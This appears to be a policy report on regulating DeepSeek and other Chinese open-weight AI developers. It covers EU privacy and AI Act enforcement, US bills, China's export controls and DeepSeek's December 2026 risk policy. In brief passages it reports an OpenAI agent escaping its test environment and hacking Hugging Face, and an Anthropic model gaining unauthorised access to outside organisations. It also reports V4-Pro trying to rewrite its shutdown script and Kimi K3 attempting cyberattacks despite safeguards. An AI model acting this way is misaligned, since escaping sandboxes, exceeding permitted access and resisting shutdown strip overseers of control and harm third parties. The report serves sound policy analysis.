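|---|---|---|
| State device bans | State employees and agencies | In force from early 2025 |
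| Defence authorisation act | The Pentagon | Law since December 2025 |
| DHS order | Federal civilian agencies; suppliers that want their business | In force; dated July 2026 |
| No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act | Federal agencies | Not passed by the end of 2025 |
| No Adversarial AI Act | Federal agencies | Not passed by 19 October 2026 |
| Hawley's decoupling bill | Americans who import, export or invest | Not law by October 2026 |
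| H.R. 8283 | The government, which would sanction foreign companies | Before the House in spring 2026 |
| Chip export rules | Nvidia and other sellers | Looser for the H20 and H200; Blackwell restricted |

Each of these bills will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends on 3 January 2027, and the sponsors would then have to reintroduce it.

H.R. 8283 comes closest to imposing an obligation on DeepSeek, because it would punish the company for its own conduct. But DeepSeek could comply by training on its own data and still publish a dangerous model. The state frontier laws, SB 53 and the RAISE Act, contain safety duties and do not exempt foreign companies, but DeepSeek's models have probably not reached their compute threshold.

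A federal law could still cover DeepSeek. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported in August that Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted a House committee to take up the FRONTIER Act in September and add rules on containing AI models. His proposal followed an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, both subject to American law. If Congress defined frontier developers by a threshold of 10^26 operations, as the states do, the federal law would probably not cover DeepSeek either. A lower threshold could cover it, but Congress would still need a way to make a company in China comply.

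## How European regulators responded

Two EU laws already applied to foreign companies like DeepSeek: the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which is the EU's privacy law, and the AI Act. Italy used the GDPR to block DeepSeek's chatbot ten days after R1's release. Berlin's data protection authority asked Apple and Google to remove the app in Germany, and both refused. None of the privacy cases affected R1's weights. The AI Act covers published weights but requires little from the developer of an open model below its compute threshold. By early December 2026, the European Commission had not announced any action against DeepSeek under the Act.

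### Italy's order

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, wrote to DeepSeek's companies in Hangzhou and Beijing on 28 January 2025. According to Garante privacy's *IA* (2025), the Garante saw a possible high risk to the data of millions of people in Italy. It asked what personal data the companies collected, from what sources, for what purposes and on what legal basis, and whether they stored the data in China.

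DeepSeek answered the next day. According to Garante privacy's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025), the order that followed, DeepSeek said that it had not entered the Italian market and had no plans to, that it had removed its app from the Italian app stores, and that the GDPR did not apply to it. On 30 January the Garante found that the app was gone from the stores but that registered users could still log in through the website. The GDPR applied to DeepSeek because it covers foreign companies that offer services to people in the EU, and the website was such a service.

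The Garante, Italy's data protection authority, found several violations. DeepSeek had not properly answered its questions, had published an incomplete privacy policy in English only, and had not given a legal basis for each use of personal data. It also stored the data in China without the required safeguards and had no representative in the EU. The Garante ordered the two companies behind DeepSeek to immediately stop processing the data of people in Italy, and opened a full investigation.

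Because DeepSeek had already withdrawn the app, the order mainly extended the withdrawal to the website and prevented the company from putting the app back. The Garante had blocked ChatGPT in a similar way in March 2023, but OpenAI changed its privacy notices and was back within weeks. DeepSeek did not follow that example, and *DeepSeek One Year Later* (Christakis and Raj, 2026) reports that the Italian ban was still in force a year later.

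DeepSeek was more cooperative in South Korea, where it worked with the privacy regulator and restored its service within ten weeks. Christakis and Raj attribute the difference partly to the Korean regulator's record of tough enforcement and partly to how much DeepSeek wanted each market. A privacy law can therefore change a Chinese developer's behaviour, but only if losing the market would harm the developer.

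DeepSeek's clearest concession in Europe was to appoint an Austrian firm, Prighter, as its representative, which regulators can contact instead of a company abroad. Hersey's *DeepSeek sees new EU data scrutiny amid confusion over new privacy terms* (2025) reports that German regulators had jointly asked about a representative in February 2025. *DeepSeek and the China data question*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, dates the appointment to late May, four months after the Italian order. The appointment gave regulators an address in the EU but did not move DeepSeek's data or assets there. DeepSeek's *Privacy Policy* (2026) still names the Hangzhou company as the one that controls the service.

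### Berlin's request to Apple and Google

The Berlin authority first approached DeepSeek directly, asking it on 6 May 2025 to make its data transfers to China lawful, stop them, or withdraw its apps from the German stores. DeepSeek did none of these. Meike Kamp, the Berlin commissioner, could have fined the company but decided not to because she could not have enforced the fine in China, according to The Edge Singapore (2025).

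Berlin's data protection authority (BlnBDI) turned to Apple and Google, which, unlike DeepSeek, have offices in the EU. Under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, anyone can notify a platform of illegal content, and the platform must then decide what to do about it. In *Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection notifies Apple and Google in Germany* (2025), the authority announced on 27 June that it had reported the DeepSeek app to both companies as illegal content. It argued that DeepSeek had not shown that German users' data had the same protection in China as in the EU, because Chinese authorities have extensive rights of access and users have no effective legal remedy.

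Phone apps are distributed mainly through Apple and Google, so the plan could have worked, but a notice of this kind is not an order. By August Google had said it did not intend to remove the app, according to Pulse-Z's *Berlin pushes back*. BlnBDI's annual report, *Jahresbericht 2025*, states that both companies refused. The authority planned to file a complaint through the platforms' own complaints procedure, and could then go to an out-of-court dispute body. At the end of 2025, the request had not changed anything for German users.

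Berlin's legal argument was open to dispute, which helps explain the refusal. Berlin relied on the GDPR's rules for transferring data abroad. IAPP points out that, according to the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities, these rules do not apply when a foreign company collects data directly from users. Berlin may be able to answer this objection because it described DeepSeek as passing the data to other Chinese companies for processing. The Garante's order had a stronger legal basis because it relied on the GDPR's security rules, which IAPP says still apply to direct collection.

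The Cross-Border Data Forum's *From Transfers to Takedowns* objects more broadly that such notices would make Apple and Google judge complicated privacy disputes, and that an app might be considered illegal in one EU country and legal in another.

### Ireland, France and the European board

Ireland's Data Protection Commission, the lead regulator for many American technology companies, sent DeepSeek questions on 29 January 2025. Christakis and Raj found no public information about the outcome. The French authority, the CNIL, said on 30 January that its AI department was analysing the chatbot and would question the company. Greece opened an investigation in February, and Pulse-Z credits Greek pressure for the appointment of the representative.

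DeepSeek had no establishment in the EU, so every national authority could act on its own, whereas a company with its European headquarters in Dublin deals mainly with the Irish regulator. Italy could therefore block the service in two days, but its order applied only in Italy. Christakis and Raj list investigations in twelve other EU countries.

The EDPB discussed DeepSeek at its meeting on 11 February 2025 and expanded its ChatGPT task force to cover AI enforcement in general. This gave the authorities a place to coordinate, but they did not issue a joint order against DeepSeek.

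Christakis and Raj conclude that regulation kept DeepSeek's market share low in the West, while its downloads worldwide rose by 960% in the nine months after R1. The effect of regulation is hard to establish because German users could still download the app, and DeepSeek's share might have been low anyway given ChatGPT's two-year head start.

### Why an order against the app leaves the weights alone

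The Italian order covers what DeepSeek does with personal data collected through its chatbot. An Italian hospital that runs R1 on its own servers sends no data to DeepSeek and is itself responsible for its patients' data under the GDPR, as with any other software. Berlin's notice is narrower and covers only the apps in two stores.

This is a reasonable outcome for privacy, because no conversations go to China. But a privacy order does not help a regulator worried about cyberattacks that use downloaded copies of the model.

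The GDPR might still apply to the weights. In a December 2024 opinion, the EDPB said that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous, and that a company deploying a model should check whether the developer processed personal data unlawfully. An authority could use this opinion against European companies that run R1, but it would have to pursue them one at a time. Neither the Italian order nor the Berlin notice took this approach.

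### What the AI Act requires of a foreign developer

The AI Act applies to anyone who places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever they are based and whether or not they charge for it, so a free download can count. According to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*, the Commission's guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if it can generate language and its training took more than 10^23 operations. R1's training took about 36 times that many.

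The EU AI Act's duties for developers of general-purpose AI models began on 2 August 2025, but developers of models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. This grace period covers R1, released in January 2025, but not DeepSeek's models from 2026.

Open-source models are exempt from some of the duties. To qualify, the developer must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use, under a licence that lets anyone use, change and redistribute the model. R1's MIT License meets the licensing condition. The exemption ends if the model passes the 10^25 threshold or the Commission designates it as having systemic risk.

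| Duty | Open-source model | Open-source model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for regulators | Exempt | Required |
| Information for companies that build on the model | Exempt | Required |
| Authorised representative in the EU | Exempt | Required |
| Policy on complying with EU copyright law | Required | Required |
| Public summary of the training data | Required | Required |
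| Risk assessment, incident reports and cybersecurity | Not required | Required |

Unless the Commission designates R1 as a model with systemic risk, DeepSeek will need only a copyright policy and a summary of the model's training data once the grace period ends, and neither addresses whether the model is dangerous.

An authorised representative under the AI Act must check that the developer has prepared the technical documentation, keep a copy for ten years and answer the regulator's questions. If it has reason to think the developer is breaking the Act, it must resign and tell the regulator why. The exemption therefore removes the regulator's contact in the EU for the developers that are hardest to reach. A developer in China has to appoint a representative only if its model is above the threshold or the Commission designates it, and the developer normally calculates for itself whether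 the model is above the threshold.

Under the Commission's guidelines, developers also lose the open-source exemption if their licences restrict commercial use or require some users to obtain separate terms. The newer Chinese licences that make large commercial users negotiate separately would probably disqualify their developers, who would then need a representative even for a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP.

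### When a European company becomes the provider

If European regulators cannot enforce their rules against DeepSeek, they might instead hold a European company responsible for modifying its model. Under the Commission's guidelines, such a company becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification uses more than one-third of the compute used to train the original. Its duties, such as documenting the changes and the new training data, then apply only to the modification.

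One-third of R1's training compute is about 1.2 × 10^24 operations. At the rate DeepSeek achieved for V3, that would take about a million GPU hours and cost about $2 million at DeepSeek's assumed rental price. Few modifications are that large. If a European company had downloaded V3-Base and made R1 from it, using about 5% of V3's GPU hours, the guidelines would not have counted that company as the provider, despite the large gain in mathematics.

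Removing safeguards costs even less, an estimated $4,400 for GLM-5.3. A company could therefore release a much more dangerous version of a Chinese model in Europe without taking on any of a model provider's duties. The Commission set the compute threshold high to avoid burdening thousands of companies that make minor changes, but compute is as poor a measure of a modification's danger as it is of a model's.

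If a model's original developer clearly excludes the EU market, a company that builds the model into a product and sells it there becomes the model's provider. This gives the Commission someone in Europe to regulate. This rule does not apply to R1 because its licence excludes nobody.

European companies that build products on a model can also help with enforcement by complaining to the Commission if the model's developer breaks the rules (European Commission, *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models*, 2026). But a company that got its model free from DeepSeek has little reason to complain and risk losing the next version.

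### Who signed the Code of Practice

The Act's duties are broad, so the Commission had independent experts write a voluntary code that explains how to meet them. They published it on 10 July 2025, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes the safety and security chapter as relevant only to "the small number of providers of the most advanced models", repeating the assumption that frontier AI has few developers.

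In September 2026 the Commission listed 21 companies that had signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the safety chapter. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot, Z.ai and MiniMax were not on the list, and neither was Meta.

The Commission concentrates on checking whether signatories follow the code. A company that has not signed must still obey the Act, but has to show in some other way that it does. The absence of the Chinese companies is therefore not evidence of a violation, though it leaves the Commission with no public commitment from any of them to measure their conduct against.

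Neither DeepSeek nor the other four Chinese companies appear to have announced a representative under the AI Act. DeepSeek does not need one if its recent models are still trained with fewer than 10^25 operations and released under open licences. Prighter represents DeepSeek under the GDPR, which is a separate appointment. Prighter's founder, Andreas Mätzler, writes that the firm also represents developers of general-purpose models, but he does not name them.

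### The AI Office since August 2026

The Commission's AI Office enforces the rules on general-purpose models, but for the rules' first year it could only ask for cooperation. In March 2026 one of its officials said larger developers had been hesitant to share information, including the training data summary the AI Act requires (Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*).

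The AI Office's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. According to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, the office can demand documents, test models and require access to them, order changes, have a model taken off the market, and impose fines. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026). For a company with a turnover below €500 million, the limit is therefore €15 million, about three times what DeepSeek said it cost to train V3.

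Five days before the enforcement powers began, Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit responsible for evaluating models had 36 staff. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites the think tank Pour Demain's recommendation to increase the staff supervising general-purpose models to at least 160 by 2030. A team of 36 might be able to oversee four leading developers, but could hardly oversee all the developers that follow them as well.

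The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that there were two sets of questions. One went to some of the developers of the most advanced models and covered protection against theft, access for outside evaluators and monitoring of how customers use the models. The other, on copyright, went to more than 30 companies that had not published a training data summary or had ignored informal questions.

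Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, did not say who had received the requests. Chinese developers could well be among the 30, since copyright and training data are the areas where even open-source developers have obligations. If a company does not answer, the Commission can repeat the request and then fine it.

OpenAI and Anthropic are the only companies known by name to have received the AI Office's requests. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report, connects the requests to two incidents that summer. An OpenAI agent had escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The AI Office wrote to both companies because it considered the documents they had volunteered to be insufficient. Legal experts disagree about whether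 the Act covers these incidents.

The AI Office can evidently make demands of developers outside Europe, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, but both have signed the code and want European customers. If the office fined DeepSeek, it would face the same problem as Kamp in Berlin.

It could still do more about DeepSeek than a privacy regulator can. Like CAISI, it can test published weights without DeepSeek's permission. It could also order DeepSeek to withdraw a model from the EU market. DeepSeek could comply by closing its service to Europeans and taking down its own copy of the weights, but the copies that European companies and individuals already had would still work.

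### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws, in November 2025. It postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those that select job applicants, but did not delay the AI Office's powers over general-purpose models. According to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, the high-risk rules now apply from 2 December 2027, or from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery.

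The EU postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules but left the rules for model developers on schedule. The high-risk rules bind the companies that build and use a system, whatever model it runs on. Under them, a European company that used R1 to rank job applicants would have to manage the risks and keep a person in charge. The delay matters for DeepSeek's weights because these rules work better than the rest of the Act when a model's developer is out of regulators' reach.

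Another amendment could make DeepSeek's own products easier to oversee. It gives the AI Office central oversight of AI systems built on general-purpose models, so that developers don't have to deal with many national regulators (European Commission). Because DeepSeek's chatbot runs on the company's own model, the AI Office could handle a case under the AI Act by itself, whereas the GDPR case involved more than a dozen authorities.

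### Lighter rules or an opening for European developers

European governments were already under pressure to simplify their rules when R1 appeared. President Emmanuel Macron promised to simplify them at the Paris AI summit in February 2025. In July, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked the Commission to suspend the AI Act's main obligations for two years. It refused, but proposed the Omnibus four months later. R1 gave people who wanted lighter rules an example to cite. If a company with about 150 employees and restricted chips could match OpenAI in mathematics, a lack of money no longer seemed enough to explain Europe's weakness, and regulation was an obvious alternative explanation.

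The example does not support that conclusion very well. A European company that had released R1 in January 2025 would have had no duties under the Act's rules for general-purpose models, which did not yet apply. Once they did, it would have had to provide only the copyright policy and the data summary. The copyright policy could be a real burden, since developers must comply when website owners refuse to let their texts be used for training. But DeepSeek's advantages were its engineers and hardware worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and few European companies had either.

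Bruegel, an economic think tank in Brussels, presented R1 as an opportunity in *How DeepSeek has changed artificial intelligence and what it means for Europe* (2025). It argued that the cost of developing models was shifting from pretraining to cheaper fine-tuning, so European companies could build smaller, specialised models on top of large ones, and that governments should support them. Bruegel considered investment in large models and the data centres to train them riskier, because competition was pushing prices down. In February 2025, however, the EU had announced a €200 billion investment initiative for AI.

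Part of Bruegel's argument rests on a mistaken account of R1. The think tank wrote that DeepSeek had generated its 800,000 training examples with the help of Qwen, Llama and probably o1. By DeepSeek's account, the examples came from its own models and data, and it distilled R1 into smaller Qwen and Llama models. R1 is therefore a poor example of a company catching up by borrowing from others, much weaker than the smaller models, which are also closer to what Bruegel wanted European companies to build.

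Bruegel also recognised a difficulty with its advice. If developers can all distil each other's models, competition increases and users pay less, but developers have little reason to pay for the next large model. Bruegel thought policymakers could reduce the protection of such investments because AI makes innovation cheaper, but should not remove it entirely. European governments have more reason than the American government to tolerate distillation, since most of their developers would be learning from other companies' models.

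Christakis and Raj point out that European regulators, by restricting a Chinese competitor in the privacy cases, may have made Europe more dependent on American AI companies. This applies mainly to the chatbot, because a European company can still build on R1's weights and avoid both the Chinese service and the American ones. But it would still need someone else to train the base model. If Europe followed Bruegel's advice and left the largest models to others, its developers would depend on what American and Chinese companies chose to publish.

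## Chinese rules and DeepSeek's own release policy

DeepSeek is based in China, so the Chinese government can enforce orders against it that American and European regulators could not. So far the government has regulated chatbots mainly to control the content that reaches the Chinese public. In October 2026 it proposed export controls that might also apply to new open-weight models. On 3 December DeepSeek published a policy under which it might withhold the weights of its most capable models.

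### The generative AI measures of 2023

China's main rule for chatbots is the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, which took effect on 15 August 2023. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, issued it with six other agencies. The science ministry had coordinated China's AI plan of 2017, when the agencies that control online content played only a marginal role, according to Carnegie Endowment's *China's AI Policy in the DeepSeek Era* (2025). The 2023 rule is much closer to the CAC's usual work. A company that offers generative AI to the public in mainland China must:

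- keep the service from producing banned content, such as calls to overthrow the state
- train on lawfully obtained data
- stop illegal output when it finds any, correct the model and tell the authorities
- pass a security assessment and file its algorithm with the CAC, if the service could influence public opinion

These duties apply to DeepSeek's chatbot, but the Measures exempt organisations that develop generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. The Measures therefore do not apply when a programmer in Texas downloads R1.

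The Measures deal with dangerous capabilities only indirectly. They ban content that endangers national security or promotes terrorism, so the CAC could probably punish a company whose chatbot explained how to build a weapon. But they set no compute threshold, and they do not require developers to test whether a model can write exploits before releasing it for download.

China also has binding rules on content labelling and incident reporting, and voluntary national standards for managing AI risks. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) found that these give Chinese companies stronger baseline accountability than Western ones on some indicators. Companies can ignore the standards, even though these are closer in subject to the American frontier laws than the binding rules are.

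Webster (2026) points out in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Chinese content rules have some effect on the weights foreigners download, because developers build some political discipline into a model before release.

### Why Beijing has allowed open weights

Webster, who studies Chinese technology policy at Stanford, has no doubt that the government could stop a Chinese company from publishing weights, by law or by other means. He concludes that officials did not consider the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk. Officials also had reasons to welcome these releases. Open weights put Chinese technology into products around the world, attract investors and staff to start-ups, and undercut expensive American services. They also suit companies with too few chips to serve every user themselves. Meinhardt and Nong (2025) found in *Beyond DeepSeek*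 that state support contributed substantially to the growth of Chinese open-weight models, but they saw no guarantee that it would continue.

In July 2026 President Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that "We must … encourage open source and openness". Webster disagrees with listeners who thought this settled China's policy on open models, because Xi also asked for "security and controllability" and ended by calling for better protection against loss of control. The phrase about open source goes back to the 2017 plan, which predates large language models. The 2023 Measures also give development and security equal weight, so official language is consistent with either encouraging or restricting open release.

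Webster doubts that fear of dissidents will change the government's mind, because reaching many people online in China requires passing several identity checks, and the hardware to run the best models at full capacity can cost millions of dollars. He thinks cyberattacks are a more plausible reason. In Shen (2026), *China weighs open-weight AI's security risks against national tech innovation strategy*, Mark Witzke of the University of California San Diego similarly says that as open-weight models approach the abilities of Anthropic's Mythos, China may decide that they are too dangerous to release.

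Webster is less sure that a particular level of ability would be decisive. China is already very vulnerable to American espionage and sabotage, so a better public model would add less to that danger than it might seem. Other attackers would need expertise and computing power as well as the model. A demonstration that a model could help make a biological weapon might alarm China's leaders more, but they could respond by requiring developers to filter the training data or strengthen refusals. Chinese officials may also expect American companies to run into new dangers first, which would give China a few months to stop the release of a comparable Chinese model.

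GLM-5.3 is an early test of that last argument. Officials had about four months' warning from Mythos Preview, but Z.ai still published the weights, which suggests that the government's threshold, if it has one, is higher than many foreign observers expected. But officials may not have known how capable GLM-5.3 was. Anthropic's finding that the two models were about equally good at building exploits came a month after the weights were published.

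### The export controls proposed in October 2026

The commerce ministry had been discussing restrictions since June. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* describes closed-door talks with companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu (Z.ai) about foreign access to China's most advanced models, both open and closed. The options ranged from light registration for basic tools to keeping the most capable future models inside China. According to TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology*, industry participants reportedly warned that tighter controls could slow innovation and make it harder for Chinese companies to compete abroad.

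On 16 October China's government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft covers deploying a restricted model overseas, but not foreigners' use of it through a website, app or programming interface (API). It exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and offers simplified licensing for open-source exports. The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would stay freely exportable and that the controls were partly meant to prevent misuse. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

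The exemption should cover R1, whose weights have been public since January 2025. It may not cover unpublished models. The draft offers simplified licensing for open-source exports, so some first releases would presumably need a licence. Chinese officials could then stop DeepSeek from publishing a new model's weights, which no American or European regulator can do.

However, an export licence is a poor substitute for a safety test, because officials could refuse one to protect a commercial advantage or grant one for a dangerous model that they wanted foreigners to adopt. The draft also gives companies a reason to keep their best models closed, because they could sell API access to a restricted model without a licence.

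In *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (The Straits Times, 2026), columnist Catherine Thorbecke concluded that Beijing was making clear it could cut off the supply of open models but was not doing so.

### DeepSeek's policy of 3 December 2026

DeepSeek posted a 12-page summary of its policy on systemic risk, its first public account of when it would withhold weights. The document was gone from the company's website the next day, according to Guancha's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), which gave no reason for the removal. Users had saved copies. DeepSeek may be revising the policy or may have dropped it, so these rules may not apply to its next model.

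The policy would be a big change for DeepSeek. In September 2025 the company had reportedly completed an evaluation of frontier risks but not published the results (Chang and Hsiao, in *DeepSeek AI conducts undisclosed risk evaluation amid heightened Chinese regulatory scrutiny*). A few months later Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* noted that V3.2 had apparently been released without any prior safety testing. In July 2026 DeepSeek received a failing grade in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*.

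The policy covers four risk areas, which nearly match those in the EU's Code of Practice for models with systemic risk:

- large-scale cyberattacks
- chemical and biological weapons
- harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers
- loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably steer, change or shut down the model

In each area, DeepSeek's testers ask what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the available safeguards reduce the risk to an acceptable level. 刘 (2026) explains in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* that the second question matters because a model that can deceive people but shows no tendency to do so is a different case from one that tends to deceive them.

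TMTPost reports that DeepSeek will first decide whether to offer a model through its website and API, and then whether to publish its weights. With R1, it did both at the same time. Before it publishes any weights, DeepSeek must repeat the tests without the hosted service's safeguards, because people who download the model do not get them.

DeepSeek commissioned Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, to test V4-Pro, and Concordia published the results on 25 November. In one test, the model tried to rewrite its shutdown script 12% of the time with DeepSeek's filters active and 40% of the time without them, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). A test of the hosted service alone would have missed most of the behaviour that a user of the weights might see.

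### How DeepSeek would treat a model at each level

DeepSeek compares a new model with two groups, the strongest open-weight models and the leading closed models. It assigns a level separately in each risk area, so a model with mediocre overall scores can still be at the highest level for cyberattacks. Zhidongxi's *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (2026) gives the fullest account of the levels:

| Level | Ability in the risk area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
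|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Ordinary assessment, including tests without the service's safeguards |
| L2 | Equal to or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed models | Red-line analysis, measures to reduce the risk, consideration of a phased release, committee approval |
| L3 | Equal to or above the leading closed models | No publication unless the red-line analysis shows a documented safety margin; committee approval |

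DeepSeek takes its red lines, the levels of risk it will not accept, from a framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. The laboratory has used an earlier version of the framework for its own risk assessments (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*). According to Guancha, the framework defines a risk by where the model runs, who might cause the harm and what the model enables them to do.

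If a new DeepSeek model is slightly worse at cyberattacks than the best open-weight model and no better in the other three areas, it is L1 in all four, and DeepSeek can publish it after the ordinary tests. If it is better at cyberattacks than any open-weight model but still behind the closed ones, it is L2 in that area. DeepSeek must then reduce the risk, preferably by methods that still work after release, and the committee must agree. DeepSeek's best models compete with the strongest open-weight models but usually trail the closed leaders by some months, so many of its flagship releases would probably be L2 in at least one area.

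If the model also matches the leading closed models, it is L3 for cyberattacks, and DeepSeek must show that the remaining risk is safely below the red line before publishing the weights. It could still offer the model through its own service, where it can monitor requests and change the safeguards. According to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026), DeepSeek can pause the release, switch to another version or remove the dangerous capability if the risk is unacceptable.

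GLM-5.3 shows how difficult the classification could be. If DeepSeek had built it, the model would have been L3 based on its score for finding known flaws, which was slightly higher than the scores of the leading public models. It would have been L2 based on its ability to exploit real flaws, where it was far behind them. DeepSeek would therefore have had to prove a safety margin under one test but not the other.

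The levels work better than a compute threshold for catching efficient followers. They depend on what a model can do, so a developer cannot avoid them by training with little compute. R1 fell outside the American definitions because DeepSeek trained it with little compute.

### What the policy leaves open

DeepSeek relies on expert judgment and sets no fixed numerical limits, so two honest evaluators could put the same model at different levels. Fixed limits would have problems too, because the tests go out of date within months. But judgment is harder for outsiders to check, and DeepSeek has not promised to publish its full analyses. For an L3 model, the company documents the required safety margin internally.

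DeepSeek promises to publish a description with every general-purpose model, listing the risk areas it tested, the main results, including those of outside evaluators, and its reasons for the release. Outsiders can compare these claims with their own tests once they have the weights, but by then DeepSeek can no longer withdraw the weights.

DeepSeek's own employees make its release decisions. Its new ethics committee has at least seven members, drawn from management and the security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026). The committee may invite outside experts when necessary. The policy separates the teams that evaluate a model from those that manage its release, which should help keep evaluations independent, although people from the model and product teams also sit on the committee.

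Because DeepSeek compares its models with others, when a competitor publishes a more dangerous model, DeepSeek can classify one of nearly the same ability as L1 and release it after ordinary checks. After Z.ai published GLM-5.3, for example, a slightly weaker DeepSeek model would have been L1 for cyberattacks. This is partly reasonable, because one more such model adds less risk than the first. But if every company followed the same rule, the least cautious developer would set the standard for all of them. DeepSeek says it will also record a release's cumulative contribution to risk, which could correct for this if the committee gives it enough weight.

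The tests without safeguards may also be too easy to pass. Switching off the service's filters leaves the refusals the model learned in training, which users can also remove cheaply, as with GLM-5.3. To measure what an attacker could do with the weights, DeepSeek's testers would also have to retrain the model to stop refusing.

Most importantly, the policy is voluntary. 刘 doubts whether companies will keep such promises when safety conflicts with their commercial interests. Keeping them can hurt a company. OpenAI said that pausing work on its strongest models in September had put it at a competitive disadvantage, TMTPost reports. DeepSeek has more reason than most companies to publish its models, because they made it well known. But it also has a commercial reason to hold back its best model and sell access to it, so withholding the weights would not prove that the safety policy had worked.

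### Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot

According to Guancha, Alibaba and Tencent recently announced that they would reduce their advanced models' ability to carry out cyberattacks, to make releasing open weights safer. This approach changes the model itself, whereas DeepSeek's policy mainly determines which models it may release. If the capability is really gone, removing the safeguards will not restore it, though a skilled user might be able to retrain the model. Reducing the capability may also make the model less useful to defenders, who need to find flaws in order to fix them.

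Earlier in 2026, Alibaba kept the weights of its strongest Qwen 3.6 model private and offered the model only through its API. Webster thinks it did so for business reasons, since Alibaba sells cloud computing. It resumed publishing the weights of its top models with Qwen 3.8.

According to Webster, American and British government evaluators found that Moonshot's Kimi K3 tried to build exploits and carry out cyberattacks despite its safeguards. They rated the leading Chinese models' offensive abilities well below those of the best American ones. Moonshot has sought a share of the revenue that other companies earn by hosting its models. Contracts with those hosts could give it some influence over how they run the models, but none over people who run the weights themselves.

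### What Washington and Beijing could reach together

American and Chinese officials held talks on AI safety in September 2026. Talks impose no duties on developers, but the two governments could together regulate nearly all the companies that matter. The ten or so companies known to be at the frontier or within a year of it are all American or Chinese. *Red Lines* (2026), an American study of the security risks of Chinese AI, counts at least seven Chinese developers of highly capable open-weight systems, which would raise the total to about twelve, still few enough for two regulators to supervise.

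The best-known company outside the United States and China is Mistral, in France. It came last in the Future of Life Institute's July ranking, but the European Union can regulate it. The few-developers assumption is therefore much more plausible if a group of governments regulates than if a single government does.

Governments need more than the ability to reach a company. xAI, an American company, also received a failing grade from the institute in July. The American and Chinese governments would need a common definition that covered efficient followers, which the American compute thresholds do not. They would also have to agree on open weights, although China gains foreign users and influence from free models while American companies lose customers to them. A Chinese official might suspect that a safety rule against publishing weights was really meant to protect OpenAI's prices.

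Neither government would have to trust the other completely, because CAISI can test Chinese weights once they are public, and Chinese evaluators can do the same with American ones. For models that companies keep private, each government would depend much more on what the other disclosed. Even a good agreement would apply only to future releases.

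## What obligations achieve when they bind only domestic developers

Until governments agree on common rules, each country's duties for AI developers bind mainly the companies based there. Some opponents of regulation concluded from R1 that such duties burden American developers and protect nobody, because a dangerous user can download a Chinese model instead. This argument is fairly strong against rules that try to keep an ability from criminals permanently, since trailing developers usually catch up within months, but weak against rules on testing, security and how developers use their models internally.

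### The objection and who has used it

The objection has four premises:

1. Anyone can get a foreign model that is about as capable as the domestic ones.
2. Domestic duties do not bind the developer of that model.
3. The people whom the duties would stop can switch to the foreign model.
4. The duties cost domestic developers money or time.

If all four are true, the duties add cost without adding safety.

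Vice President J.D. Vance came close to this argument at the Paris AI summit on 11 February 2025, three weeks after R1's release. He warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. The University of Virginia quotes him as wanting American AI to remain "the gold standard worldwide". He cautioned other governments against cheap, subsidised technology from authoritarian states, but he did not name DeepSeek or argue that its models made American safety rules pointless.

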